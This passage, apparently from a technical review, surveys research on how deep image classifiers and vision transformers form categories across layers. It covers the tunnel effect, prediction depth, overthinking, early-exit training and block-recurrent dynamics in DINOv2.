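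He and Su argue that equal factors make a network's separation less sensitive to small changes in its weights. Suppose two layers together reduce D to a sixteenth of its value. Their factors could be 1/4 and 1/4, or 1/2 and 1/8. If a disturbance adds a small amount ε to both factors, the product rises by about 0.5ε in the first case and 0.625ε in the second. This is a reason to prefer equal factors, but it doesn't explain why training would produce them. Real disturbances also need not be the same size in every layer.

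Parker and colleagues used almost the same measure and found a plateau in the deeper layers, even for a fully connected network on FashionMNIST. Their network was 4,096 units wide instead of 100, and they trained it with a squared-error loss. A constant factor seems to result from particular networks and training settings rather than from depth in general.

Averages over all classes can also hide uneven progress in individual classes. Mahaut and Baroni (2026), in *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations*, trained a separate probe for each ImageNet class at each layer of ConvNeXt, a large convolutional classifier. Accuracy for pizza reached 100% in an early layer, dropped to 50% for a few layers, and then jumped up and down. They tested on a tenth of the validation set, which has only about five pizza photographs, so some of this variation must be noise. But the curves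 for a vision transformer tested the same way were smoother.

### The same factor in deep linear networks

Theorists have tried to derive such a law for deep linear networks, in which each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix. Yaras, Wang and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Law of Parsimony in Gradient Descent for Learning Deep Linear Networks* that training from a suitable starting point changes only a small part of each matrix, and used this to describe how classes separate from layer to layer.

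In October 2026, Gawade and colleagues gave an explicit formula for the trace ratio. Each layer multiplies it by the same factor, approximately 1 − r/N, where N is the width of the layers and r is a number that depends on the data and the network. Over L layers, this gives

final trace ratio / initial trace ratio ≈ e^(−rL/N)

For wide networks, r and the total reduction depend on depth and width only through L/N. If r is 32, for example, 16 layers of width 256 reduce the trace ratio to e⁻² (about 14%) of its initial value. A network with 32 layers of width 512 reduces it by about the same amount, but each layer contributes half as much to the exponent.

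The result requires every pair of images from the same class to be equally similar, and every pair from different classes to be equally similar. A husky would then have to resemble a teapot as much as it resembles a malamute, which is far from true in ImageNet. Under this assumption, the class means already have equal lengths and maximal angles at the input, so the theory can't describe how the angles grow. Gawade and colleagues used a noisy form of gradient descent to train linear networks on artificial data. The first layers reduced the ratio more slowly than the formula predicted, while the later layers matched it.

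This probably doesn't explain the law that He and Su found. They point out that linear transformations leave D roughly unchanged, so they consider the non-linear functions essential. But a linear step can change the trace ratio. In the husky and teapot example, dividing the second number by 8 is a linear step, and it reduces the trace ratio from 1.89 to 0.14 without affecting D.

### Extractor and tunnel

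In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) propose that large classifiers divide into two parts. The early layers, called the extractor, make the classes linearly separable. The remaining layers, called the tunnel, compress the activations and add little to the accuracy of a linear probe. They place the start of the tunnel at the first layer where a probe reaches 95% of the accuracy it has at the end of the network, or 98% under a stricter rule.

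| Network | Training data | Tunnel starts (95% rule) | Tunnel starts (98% rule) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 13 layers | CIFAR-10 | layer 4 | layer 5 |
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-10 | 7 | 7 |
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-100 | 8 | 8 |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-10 | 20 | 29 |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-100 | 29 | 30 |

The boundary between the extractor and the tunnel is clear in VGG-19, but in ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 it moves by nine layers when the threshold changes by three percentage points. Making the fully connected network deeper lengthened the tunnel but not the extractor. This agrees with Galanti and colleagues' findings on effective depth.

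Masarczyk and colleagues measured compression by counting the directions in which a layer's activations vary appreciably. In the tunnels of the fully connected network and VGG-19, this number fell to about the number of classes. In ResNet-34, it stayed higher and rose sharply at layer 29 before falling again.

In VGG-19, the images of each class also moved closer to their class mean throughout the tunnel, while the class means moved apart. Parker and colleagues had found that within-class variation levelled off in deeper layers on the same dataset, CIFAR-10. The falling number of directions may reconcile these findings, since activations that vary in only about ten directions have lost most of the variation that D ignores.

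Masarczyk and colleagues then trained linear probes on the layers of CIFAR-10 networks to recognise ten classes from CIFAR-100. In most cases, accuracy on these new classes was highest at the last layer before the tunnel and fell from there on. A linear probe can magnify a direction that a layer has shrunk, so shrinking alone need not lower accuracy. The drop suggests that the tunnel removes some of the differences between the new classes, or mixes them with other variation so that a linear probe can no longer recover them.

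The network depends on the tunnel's trained weights, although probe accuracy could give the impression that the tunnel is dispensable. When Masarczyk and colleagues reset those weights to their values before training, the network's accuracy fell significantly, even though training had changed them much less than the extractor's weights. The output matrix works only if the class is represented in a particular form, which random layers don't produce.

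### Which networks have a tunnel

All these networks learned from images of 32 by 32 pixels. Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, trained 64 networks under varied conditions, most of them on a hundred ImageNet classes, and tested each with probes on eight other datasets. They measured how much of the best layer's accuracy remained at the last layer before the output:

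accuracy retained = 100 × (probe accuracy at that layer) / (highest probe accuracy at any layer)

A network that retains 100% has no tunnel. Of the 64 networks, 39 retained less than 80% on average across the eight datasets, and four retained at least 95%.

| Comparison | Accuracy retained |
|---|---|
| Without random cropping and flipping of training images | 64.3% |
| With random cropping and flipping | 78.4% |
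| 17-layer version of VGG | 69.4% |
| 11-layer version of VGG | 89.2% |
| VGG that shrinks the grid in all five stages | 64.9% |
| VGG that leaves the grid unchanged in the first two stages | 84.4% |

The number of classes mattered most for this measure. Harun and colleagues kept the training set at 10,000 images and divided it among 10, 50 or 100 classes. The tunnel became much weaker as the number of classes increased. Adding more images per class made relatively little difference. A network that has to distinguish 100 classes can presumably discard less of what it detects, and some of what it keeps is useful for other classes too.

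Harun and colleagues also conclude that higher resolution greatly reduces the tunnel, which is a stronger claim than their figures support. Going from 32 to 224 pixels had only a small effect on accuracy retained. It had a large effect on another measure, but that measure multiplies accuracy on the training classes by accuracy on the new datasets, so it also rises when a network is better at everything.

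They then tested eight widely used models trained on the full ImageNet-1k, including vision transformers. Most had no tunnel, and the two versions of ResNet-50 had weak ones. This fits the late clustering in Doimo's ResNet152, since a network still separating 300 or 1,000 classes in its last few layers has few layers left for compression.

Even where a tunnel exists, it can be specific to the task. Masarczyk and colleagues trained VGG-19 on half of the CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other half, and found that they could swap the tunnels from before and after the second task without losing accuracy. But when Harun and colleagues repeated the experiment with ResNet-18 and two groups of 50 ImageNet classes, the swap reduced accuracy. With 32-pixel images, the network classified 64.0% of the first group correctly with its original tunnel and 37.6% with the later one. The last layers had evidently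 learned something specific to the first group's classes.

### Losing colour and texture

To test directly for some of the information that a classifier might lose, Mahaut and Baroni measured the number of edges, the warmth of the colours and the roughness of the texture in 2,000 ImageNet photographs. For each property, they grouped the 100 photographs with the highest values, 100 from the middle and the 100 with the lowest, which gave nine groups. They then calculated what share of a photograph's ten nearest neighbours in a layer shared a group with it. If the photographs were arranged at random, this would be 15.2%.

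The percentage was over 48% in the early layers of all four models compared. It fell considerably by the late layers of the two supervised classifiers, ViT and ConvNeXt. In DINOv2, which learned without labels, it stayed within 5% of its starting value until the late layers. In iGPT, which learned to predict the next pixel, it rose to 51% in the middle layers and then declined slightly.

A falling share of neighbours doesn't prove Mahaut and Baroni's conclusion that the classifiers discard this information. In the husky and teapot example, if the second number represents colour, the first husky's three nearest neighbours all share its colour value. If a later layer moves the class means from 3 and −3 to 30 and −30 and changes nothing else, the three nearest neighbours are all huskies and only one of them shares that value, but a probe can still read every photograph's colour.

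Comparing neighbours between models gives some further evidence of a loss. Mahaut and Baroni took each photograph's nearest neighbour in one model and checked its rank among the photograph's neighbours in another, scoring a perfect match as 0 and chance as 1. DINOv2's late layers predicted ViT's neighbours with a score of 0.4 or lower, but ViT predicted theirs with a score of about 0.6. DINOv2's late layers therefore seem to contain distinctions that are missing or much weaker in ViT, possibly including colour and texture.

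The training objective is a natural explanation, since the loss doesn't reward a classifier for preserving colour once it can identify the class. But DINOv2 also has almost four times as many parameters as this ViT, and Mahaut and Baroni acknowledge that its size may help it keep more information. Training one architecture on the same photographs with and without labels would separate the effect of the objective from that of size.

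DINOv2 also grouped photographs by what they show. Mahaut and Baroni compared the names people gave to 50 photographs with the names given to their neighbours. The names agreed increasingly in deeper layers of DINOv2, as they did in ViT and ConvNeXt. A network can evidently bring images of the same kind of object together while still arranging them by colour and texture.

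## Why is one image settled early and another late?

A layer can separate most images of two classes but leave a few on the wrong side, and later layers may then move those few to the correct side. To compare how early images are settled, Baldock and colleagues used prediction depth, the earliest layer at which the nearest-neighbour probe, and every probe after it, agrees with the network's final answer.

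### Working back from the final answer

Take a photograph that a seven-layer network classifies as a dog. The nearest-neighbour probes, which use 30 neighbours each, make the following predictions.

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe's prediction | cat | dog | dog | cat | dog | dog | dog |

The last disagreement with the network is at layer 4, so the prediction depth is 5, regardless of the predictions at layers 2 and 3. Baldock and colleagues also put a probe on the raw pixels, and an image has depth 0 if that probe and all later ones agree with the network.

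The depth doesn't depend on the photograph's true label. If the animal is really a cat, the network is wrong, but the depth is still 5.

A single close vote can change the depth a lot. If the neighbours at layer 4 were 16 cats and 14 dogs, swapping two of the cats for dogs would lower the depth from 5 to 2. The depth of one image in one network is therefore a rough figure, and most of the results below are averages over many networks.

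### What images with a low depth have in common

Baldock and colleagues trained ResNet18, VGG16 and a fully connected network with seven hidden layers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, FashionMNIST and SVHN. They trained 250 models for each of the twelve combinations of network and dataset, holding out a random tenth of the images each time. Each image was therefore held out about 25 times and used for training about 225 times.

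Images with low depths were mostly typical members of their class, while those with high depths were often confusing or mislabeled. In ResNet18, the average depth was lowest for FashionMNIST and highest for CIFAR-100, which has the most classes. Depths were more similar between ResNet18 and VGG16, which are both convolutional, than between VGG16 and the fully connected network.

The network classified held-out images correctly more often when their depths were low. Different models also agreed more about these images. Baldock and colleagues measured agreement as the share of models that gave the most common answer, and the lowest share at each depth fell roughly in a straight line as depth increased. An image's depth in one network also predicted how well 24 other networks agreed about it. But agreement did not guarantee accuracy, since some images with low depths repeatedly got the same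 wrong answer.

The network also tended to learn low-depth images early, meaning that its answers for them stopped changing sooner in training. The similarity between training and depth is clearest when labels are wrong. Baldock and colleagues trained VGG16 on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels randomised. Early in training, the network classified the mislabelled images by their original classes, and only later learned the random labels. Probes of the trained network showed the same order across its layers. For example, they would tend to classify an image of a frog labelled "truck" as a frog in the early layers and as a truck in the later ones.

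Finally, the network's answers were harder to overturn for images with low depths. Baldock and colleagues measured the output margin, which is the gap between the two highest logits, and estimated the input margin, which is the smallest change to the pixels that would switch the answer. In VGG16 on CIFAR-10, depth had a correlation of −0.70 with the logarithm of the output margin and −0.69 with the logarithm of the input margin.

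They then tried to change the depths by shrinking the margin. They trained VGG16 to distinguish horses from deer, using very small steps and a loss that has no further effect once an answer is correct. The average output margin fell from 16 to 0.0002, and the classes clustered only in the last layers. However, accuracy also fell, from 87.6% to 69.5%, so the classes may have clustered late simply because the network had learned less.

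### Three kinds of difficult image

An image's depth can depend on whether the network trained on it. The depth of a held-out image reflects how clearly it resembles some class, while the depth of a training image reflects how easily the network can group it with others that share its label. Baldock and colleagues combined the two depths to distinguish easy images from three kinds of difficult ones.

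| Kind of image | Depth when held out | Depth in training | Birds in CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | low | low | small garden birds |
| Looks like a different class | low | high | birds flying against a blue background |
| Ambiguous unless the label is given | high | low | ostriches |
| Ambiguous | high | high | unclear photographs and rare kinds of bird |

A held-out bird against a blue sky looks like an aeroplane to the network from the early layers on, and the network nearly always gets such images wrong. If the network trains on the image with the label "bird", the image's nearest neighbours become birds only after most of the layers. Mislabeled images behave in the same way, so we can't use the depths at which an image settles in these two cases to tell a labelling error from an unusual but correctly labelled bird.

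The early layers place the ostrich image among birds. Later layers tend to move it to another class if it was held out of training, but they keep it among birds if the model was trained on its label.

Meng, van den Elzen and Vilanova (2025), in *Towards Difficulty-Aware Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, added human judgements to the comparison, using VGG16 and the CIFAR-10 test images, each labelled by about 50 people. Some images that people found easy, such as those with text or people in the background, had high depths. A truck without a cab had a very low depth, but the network classified it as a ship. Some images that people found hard had low depths and were classified correctly, apparently because the training set contained very similar pictures. Meng and colleagues found these cases by browsing with an interactive tool. They present them as a first exploration and did not test the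 explanations they suggest.

### Right in the middle, wrong at the end

For images like the ostrich, a probe at a middle layer can give the correct category even when the network's output is wrong. Baldock and colleagues selected the 100 held-out CIFAR-10 images that best fitted this description in ResNet18. The network classified 25% of them correctly, while a nearest-neighbour probe at layer 4 classified 98% correctly.

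Much of this gap probably comes from how the images were chosen. A low depth in training means the early layers already place an image near others with its correct label, and a high depth when the image is held out means later layers change the answer. Finding such images requires training networks on their labels, so the method can't identify which new photographs need correcting.

Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2018), in *Shallow-Deep Networks*, looked for the same pattern in whole test sets. They attached six internal classifiers to convolutional networks, after about 15%, 30%, 45%, 60%, 75% and 90% of the computation. Each one shrinks the layer's grid to at most 4 by 4 positions and applies a linear classifier, so it is a kind of linear probe when the network is frozen. They say a network overthinks an image if any internal classifier labels it correctly before the output. Overthinking is wasteful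 because the remaining layers are unnecessary, and destructive if the final answer is wrong.

Their main example was VGG-16 on Tiny ImageNet, a set of 64-pixel images in 200 classes.

| Where the correct class first came top | Share of test images | Share with a wrong final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Internal classifier 1 | 24% | 3% |
| Internal classifier 2 | 15% | 4% |
| Internal classifier 3 | 14% | 3% |
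| Internal classifier 4 | 6% | 2% |
| Internal classifier 5 | 8% | 3% |
| Internal classifier 6 | 4% | 1% |
| Output | 4% | 0% |
| Nowhere | 25% | 25% |

Both columns give percentages of all test images. The network misclassified 41% of them, including 16% that at least one internal classifier had classified correctly. This destructive effect occurs in about two-fifths of this network's errors, and in up to half of the errors in the networks that Kaya and colleagues tested. It affected 4% of images in CIFAR-10, 13% in CIFAR-100 and 14% in Tiny ImageNet. At least one internal classifier was right for 95%, 81% and 69% of the images in these datasets, respectively.

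Being right once is a much weaker standard than prediction depth uses. In the example with seven layers, if the animal is a dog, overthinking starts at layer 2, even though the probe at layer 4 predicts cat. Repeated guesses alone can produce a high rate. If six classifiers each chose at random between husky and malamute, at least one would be right 98% of the time.

Real internal classifiers can make considerably different errors, although they are not independent. *Rethinking the Use of Vision Transformers for AI-Generated Image Detection* (2025) trained classifiers on different layers of CLIP, a model that learned from images and their captions, and found little overlap between the images they got wrong. The task was to recognise AI-generated images, so the overlap may differ for object classes. A useful baseline for overthinking would be how often at least one of seven separately trained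 networks is right.

A deliberately planted fault gives clearer evidence that late layers can replace a correct answer. Kaya and colleagues studied a VGG-16 trained to answer "dog" whenever a small white square appears in the corner of a CIFAR-10 image. On images with the square, the fourth internal classifier was right 87% of the time, the fifth 76%, the sixth 38% and the output 12%. The experiment does not show how often such replacements cause ordinary errors. Meng and colleagues also found misclassified images, many of them cats, whose neighbours in the inner layers consistently gave the correct class.

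Showing that the late layers cause an error requires intervening on them. *Overthinking the Truth* (2023) did this in language models whose prompts contained wrongly answered examples. Stopping at a middle layer improved the models' answers, and removing only the attention heads in the late layers had almost the same effect. A similar test for an image classifier could remove parts of its late layers and check whether it goes back to classifying the ostriches as birds.

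### Early exits and what training them changes

An early-exit network saves computation by stopping at the first internal classifier that gives some class a probability above a chosen threshold. With a frozen VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, Kaya and colleagues used at most half the full network's computation on average and kept 92.8% accuracy, compared with 93.1% for the full network. Early exits do less to prevent destructive overthinking, in which an internal classifier is right about an image but the network's final prediction is wrong. In these cases, the internal classifier gave the correct class a probability of only about 0.3, compared with 0.6 for other correct predictions, so the image usually went on to later layers.

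The layer at which an image exits is another measure of its depth, but it depends on the threshold and on how the exits were trained. *How to Train Your Multi-Exit Model?* (Kubaty, Wójcik and colleagues, 2024) compares three ways of training a network with exits. Disjoint training freezes a finished network and trains only the exits, joint training trains everything together from the start, and mixed training first trains the network alone and then everything together. The table gives ImageNet-1k accuracies for ViT-S, a small vision transformer, when the average computation per image is limited to a share of what the full network uses.

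| Training | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disjoint | 10.2% | 33.9% | 68.0% | 78.4% |
| Joint | 50.1% | 74.0% | 76.4% | 76.4% |
| Mixed | 49.5% | 75.2% | 78.3% | 78.3% |

With a quarter of the computation, the jointly trained model was almost five times as accurate as the frozen one. Joint training also trains the early layers to make the class easy to read, so the exits' own weights can't account for the whole difference. Kubaty and colleagues found that activations varied in more independent directions when the exits could influence the earlier layers. In a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, joint training also reached a different region of low loss than ordinary training did.

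A jointly trained network therefore shows how early a category can form when training rewards early classification. The disjoint row applies to ordinary classifiers, and it suggests that most ImageNet photographs are not yet easy to classify a quarter of the way through the network.

### Blurred and noisy photographs

Blur and noise also make images harder to classify. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* tested whether training on blurred or noisy photographs changes how early ViT-B/16 identifies them. It fine-tuned separate copies of the model on 10,000 ImageNet photographs, one copy for each of three strengths of blur and three strengths of noise. On new blurred photographs, accuracy rose from 64.9% for the original model to 75.3% for the copy trained on the strongest blur. Training on one type of damage did not help with the other.

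On average, the correct class first took the lead at an earlier layer in the fine-tuned models, as measured by applying the output layer to the class token. The change was larger for blur than for noise. In the middle to late layers, the models trained on the heaviest damage also overtook the others in the probability they gave the correct class for photographs damaged that heavily.

The average includes only photographs for which the correct class led at some layer, and that set can differ from model to model. Suppose the correct class first leads at blocks 8 and 10 for two photographs and never leads for a third, so the average is 9. If fine-tuning changes these to 7, 9 and 12, the average rises to 9.3, although the model now does better on all three photographs. Newly recognised photographs are probably hard ones that the model identifies late, so the reported shift may be too small. Comparing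 the same photographs in both models would show whether it is.

The measure also records only the first block in which the correct class leads, and the class may lose that lead in the next block. If fine-tuning changed the output matrix as well as the blocks, part of the shift could come from a classifier that fits the middle layers better.

### The network's processing or the probe's fit

Prediction depth depends on the choice of probe. Linear probes can already separate VGG16's training images after the first convolution, so they would give nearly all of those images a depth close to 1. The layer at which an image can exit early likewise depends on the exit classifier. When Kubaty and colleagues gave a frozen vision transformer exit classifiers with two layers instead of one, its accuracy on Tiny ImageNet with a quarter of the computation rose from 26.4% to 34.0%. The nearest-neighbour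 version of prediction depth records only the layer at which an image comes to lie among images of its predicted class.

Even so, prediction depth can predict some of the network's behaviour. In *Beyond Distribution Shift*, Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023) trained ResNet18 on pairs of small images stacked one above the other. The bottom image was a coat or a dress, and in training the top image always matched it, so either half was enough to classify the pair. They then blanked out the top half.

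| Top image | Average depth of top images alone | Average depth of clothes alone | Accuracy with both halves | Accuracy with top blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 0 or 1 | 2.2 | 3.9 | 99.95% | 50.75% |
| Aeroplane or car | 6.8 | 3.9 | 99.12% | 98.95% |

The network relied on the digits, which have a lower depth than the clothes, but could do without the vehicles, which have a higher depth. Accuracy fell to chance when the digits were blanked out. Blanking alone can't explain that drop, because blanking out the vehicles did almost no harm. Two similar comparisons gave the same pattern, though less clearly in one of them. A low depth can therefore be a sign of a shortcut; for example, an image of a husky may settle early because of the snow in it.

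Using prediction depth to locate a computation is riskier. Baldock and colleagues connected the high prediction depths of mislabelled images with an earlier claim that late layers memorise. In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) tested that claim. They randomised 10% of the labels, trained a ResNet-9 until it had memorised the random labels, and reset one layer to its untrained weights. They then froze the other layers and retrained the reset layer on only the correctly labelled images.

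For most layers, including the last few, the network still gave nearly all the mislabeled images their wrong labels. The retrained layer had never seen those labels, so the other layers must have held enough information to reproduce them. If the network had not reproduced them, the test would have proved less, since retraining might have found a different solution. In another test, zeroing about five well-chosen neurons or channels was enough to change the network's answer for an average mislabeled image, compared with about 16 for a correctly labeled one. In both cases, the neurons or channels were spread over several layers.

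The two sets of results are compatible. Early layers might mark a mislabeled frog with a few activations that hardly affect its distance from other frogs, and later layers might amplify them until the frog lies among trucks. The depth would then be high even though part of the memorising happened in early layers. Shortcuts also seem to be spread across layers. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) found that shallow layers contribute mostly by encoding the misleading cue, and deep layers by losing the features that would generalise.

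Chance differences between training runs also add error. *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias* (Kwok, Anand and colleagues, 2024) compared other measures of an image's difficulty in ResNet-20 models trained on CIFAR-10. Between one average of five runs and another, the median image moved by 3% to 10% of the whole ranking, depending on the measure. Difficult images generally varied most. Prediction depth was not among the paper's main measures, but its dependence on close votes gives no reason to expect it to be steadier.

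### From small images to large vision transformers

Baldock and colleagues expected their findings to hold for larger models and datasets, but left this for later work. Two more recent studies give some indirect support, though neither measured when an object category settles. *When Does Depth Help?* (2026) studied transformers that classify rows of a table and used almost the same definition of settling, the earliest layer from which the predicted class stays the same as the final one. Many rows settled in shallow layers, but more than a quarter did not settle early, and the proportions differed widely between datasets. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) tested how well probes could tell an object from its background. Its results are consistent with this information levelling off in early layers for natural images and in later layers for harder artificial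 ones.

Results depend on the probe in transformers too. *Differentiable Kernel Ridge Regression for Deep Learning Pipelines* (2026) found that classifiers on middle layers of VGG-19 and a vision transformer tended to do better on CIFAR-10 than those on the final layer, but the size of the gain depended on the kind of classifier.

Prediction depths on ImageNet might be quite different from those on small images. In Doimo's ResNet152, most images had almost no neighbours of their own class ten layers before the output, so nearly all correctly classified images, easy or hard, would probably have high prediction depths. In the vision transformer with 24 blocks, images gained neighbours of their own class more gradually, which gives easy images more opportunity to settle before hard ones.

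A researcher would also have to choose which tokens to compare. The class token is the same for every photograph at the input, so using it would mean that no photograph could have a meaningful depth of 0. Averaged image tokens avoid this problem, but they may never match the final answer in a model that classifies from the class token.

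## Do successive layers perform different steps or repeat the same one?

For some images, a network reaches its final category halfway through its layers, but all the remaining layers still process the image. Those layers may compute something new, as in the account where layers detect edges, then parts, then objects. Or they may repeat much the same step, each time improving an estimate made by earlier layers.

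### Refining an estimate

The best-known evidence that successive layers repeat the same step comes from deleting some of them. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, trained a 15-layer VGG network and a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, then removed parts of them without retraining. Deleting any one layer of the VGG network reduced its accuracy to chance. Deleting one block of the ResNet made no noticeable difference unless that block shrinks the grid, and even then the loss was modest. With ten of its 54 blocks gone, the ResNet still had an error rate of only about 20%. Shuffling the blocks also raised the error smoothly.

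If every block built new features from the previous block's features, removing one should leave the next with input it can't use. Veit and colleagues explain the result by treating the ResNet as a collection of paths. A signal can go through or skip each of the 54 blocks, which gives 2⁵⁴ paths, and deleting a block removes only half of them.

Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, propose that all the blocks within a stage estimate the same features. The first block gives a rough estimate, the others improve it, and a new level of features begins only at the next stage. If a_k is a feature's value after block k and A is the value it is converging towards, then for every block

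average of (a_k − A) over many images = 0

In ResNet-50, this average was close to zero in the first three stages, and the spread of the errors shrank from block to block, but the blocks in the last stage underestimated the final values. The shrinking spread is weak evidence. Because A is unknown, a test needs a stand-in such as the stage's final output, and a running sum gets closer to its final value as fewer additions remain, even if those additions are random.

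Jastrzębski and colleagues tested whether the updates move the state in a useful direction. For a small update F(h), the loss L changes by roughly the product of the update and the gradient:

L(h + F(h)) ≈ L(h) + F(h)·∂L/∂h

An update therefore lowers the loss if it points against the gradient. In the ResNets they studied, every block's update did so on average, most clearly in the later blocks. They also ran the last block of a ResNet-110 another 20 times, with its output scaled down. Accuracy on the roughly 51 borderline test images rose from 43% to 53%, a gain of only about five images. Many different updates can point against the same gradient, so two blocks can both lower the loss while computing different things.

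### Phases in a vision transformer

Jacobs, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs*, looked for repetition in vision transformers. For every pair of blocks, they computed the cosine of the angle between a token's state after one block and its state after the other, and arranged the results in a square table. In all the models they examined, the high values formed squares along the diagonal, which means that the network divides into runs of neighbouring blocks with similar outputs, which they call phases.

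To find the boundaries, they considered every way of cutting a network into k phases of consecutive blocks. They scored each phase by the average similarity of all pairs of blocks in it, and chose the cut with the highest total score. For DINOv2's ViT-Base model, the best cut into two phases was between blocks 7 and 8. The best cut into three gave blocks 1–7, 8–10 and 11–12.

The boundaries between phases depend on the measure. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Mechanisms of Non-Monotonic Scaling in Vision Transformers*, compared the tokens of one image with each other within a layer. The paper also described three phases: a sharp drop in similarity, a long plateau and a final rise. The plateau lasted 6 layers in ViT-S, 12 in ViT-B and 14 in ViT-L. But ViT-B has only 12 blocks, so a 12-layer plateau leaves hardly any layers for the final rise.

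Blocks with similar outputs may still compute different things. Jacobs and colleagues therefore propose a stronger claim, the block-recurrent hypothesis. It holds that a trained vision transformer can be rewritten with far fewer distinct blocks, each applied several times in a row, with the same total amount of computation. For the three phases of DINOv2, the new network would apply one block seven times, a second three times and a third twice. Its state after each application must also closely match the state after the corresponding original block, so one application can't perform all the computation while the others do nothing.

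### Rebuilding DINOv2 from two or three blocks

To test the hypothesis, Jacobs and colleagues trained networks of this kind, called Raptor, to reproduce DINOv2's activations on ImageNet photographs. They first trained each reused block separately, using a mixture of teacher forcing and closed-loop training. In teacher forcing, the block receives DINOv2's true state at every step and predicts the next one. In closed-loop training, the block receives its own previous output, so its errors carry forward into later steps. The researchers soon phased out teacher forcing, then joined the blocks and trained the whole network in a closed loop.

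DINOv2 learned without labels and has no class vectors, so the ImageNet accuracies below come from linear classifiers trained on the final states. The last column gives scores (higher is better) for labelling every part of an image in ADE20k, a dataset of scene images.

| Network | Distinct blocks | ImageNet accuracy | ADE20k score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raptor | 2 | 81.2% | 39.6 |
| Raptor | 3 | 83.0% | 43.0 |
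| Raptor | 4 | 83.2% | 43.6 |
| DINOv2, ViT-Small | 12 | 80.9% | 44.6 |
| DINOv2, ViT-Base (the original) | 12 | 84.5% | 47.5 |

With three blocks, Raptor loses only 1.5 points on ImageNet. All three versions classify photographs better than the smaller DINOv2 model but are worse at labelling the parts of a scene. They evidently preserve the category of the whole image better than the detail at each position. The training may contribute to this, because in its final stage the single class token counted as much towards the loss as all the image tokens together.

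Closed-loop training was essential. With teacher forcing alone, the three-block Raptor reached 3.9%, and adding the closed loop raised this to 72.7%. A block trained only on DINOv2's own states has not been trained on the slightly wrong states it produces itself, so its errors build up over twelve steps. Training the joined blocks together later raised the score from 76.7% to 82.4%.

The repetitions in Raptor are also not quite identical. Each reused block receives a number for its current depth and uses it to rescale its attention output, its feed-forward output and the final result, so Raptor applies seven slightly different versions of its first block. This rescaling added 2.5 points when Jacobs and colleagues introduced it partway through their comparison of training methods.

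In a separate test, Jacobs and colleagues kept DINOv2's original weights but replaced one, two or three of its blocks with copies of other blocks. Accuracy held when the copies came from the same phase and collapsed when they came from a different one. This is more direct evidence than Raptor, since nobody trained the blocks to be interchangeable. However, blocks in the same phase are also closer together on average, and nearby blocks might be easier to swap regardless of phase. A fairer comparison would replace block 7 with block 6, from the same phase, and then with block 8, from the next one.

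### Do the phases require repetition?

Raptor reproduced the activations of untrained vision transformers even better than those of trained ones. An untrained network has learned no procedure to repeat, so a good reproduction doesn't prove that a trained network has learned one. Jacobs and colleagues conclude that the phases come partly from the residual architecture and partly from training.

They have some evidence for the second part. They trained vision transformers on CIFAR-100 with stochastic depth, which skips random blocks during training. More skipping made the blocks' outputs more similar and the network easier to reproduce. They also let one network overfit its training images, and from then on Raptor reproduced its class token less well.

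Tomar, Aasan and colleagues (2026), in *A Smaller Transformer in Your Transformer*, argue that repetition is too specific an explanation for the squares in the table. Unrelated blocks will also have similar outputs, and produce the same squares, if each makes only a small change to the residual stream. They replaced each phase with a single trained block, applied once. On natural images, the resulting networks remained competitive with the originals at half the depth. The original blocks may therefore just be making a change in several small steps that a network could make in one.

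Small steps can't be the whole explanation either. Tomar and colleagues also found that in the late layers of models trained without labels, the update was longer than the state it was added to. Their account seems to fit the earlier phases better than the last one.

Another experiment suggests that a network can repeat a step for a while but benefits from changing it at certain depths. In *One Block, Multiple Depths*, Bulat, Ouali and Tzimiropoulos (2026) trained a single block, applied twelve times, to match DINOv2's final states. A linear classifier on its final output reached 79.4% accuracy. They then kept the same attention weights at every step but stored eight feed-forward layers and had the network learn a different mixture of their weights for each depth. This raised accuracy to 83.9%, close to DINOv2's 84.5%.

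One stored layer dominated the mixture for several steps in a row, and then another did. This pattern resembles the phases in Raptor, although the training didn't specify where the changes should occur. In a version with four stored layers, Bulat and colleagues tried all 23 other ways of assigning the layers to the learned mixing weights. Every one made the final states less similar to DINOv2's.

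### Following an image as a direction

If a few blocks can reproduce a network, researchers can study an image's path through it much as a physicist studies an object moving by fixed rules. Jacobs and colleagues did this with DINOv2-Giant, a much larger model than the one they rebuilt, so the two sets of findings describe different networks.

States get longer with depth, which makes distances misleading. Suppose a state changes from (4, 3) to (8, 6) and then to (16, 12). It moves 5 units and then 10, as if it were speeding up, but its direction never changes. Dividing each state by its length leaves only the direction, and every state then becomes a point on a sphere of radius 1. The path can be summarised by the cosine of the angle between the state after each block and the final state:

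γ_b = (x_b · x_final) / (‖x_b‖·‖x_final‖)

γ must equal 1 at the end, so only its earlier values are informative. For every kind of token, γ rose in an S-shaped curve and levelled off near 1 in the late layers, so the direction had largely settled before the output.

Jacobs and colleagues then plotted the paths of images from five ImageNet classes, using only a few directions in which they varied most. The paths ended in compact regions that differed by class. DINOv2 was trained without class labels, so these regions can't result from the pull towards class vectors that produces neural collapse in ordinary classifiers. Images of the same kind apparently end up in similar directions because of what they have in common. But there were only five classes, and if they are as different as huskies and teapots, almost any good representation would separate them. The plot doesn't show whether similar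 classes, such as huskies and malamutes, would also end in separate regions.

They call the end regions attractors, which implies that the network draws nearby states towards them. To test this, they added a small random disturbance to a state and followed it through the remaining blocks. On average, the disturbed path bent back towards the original one.

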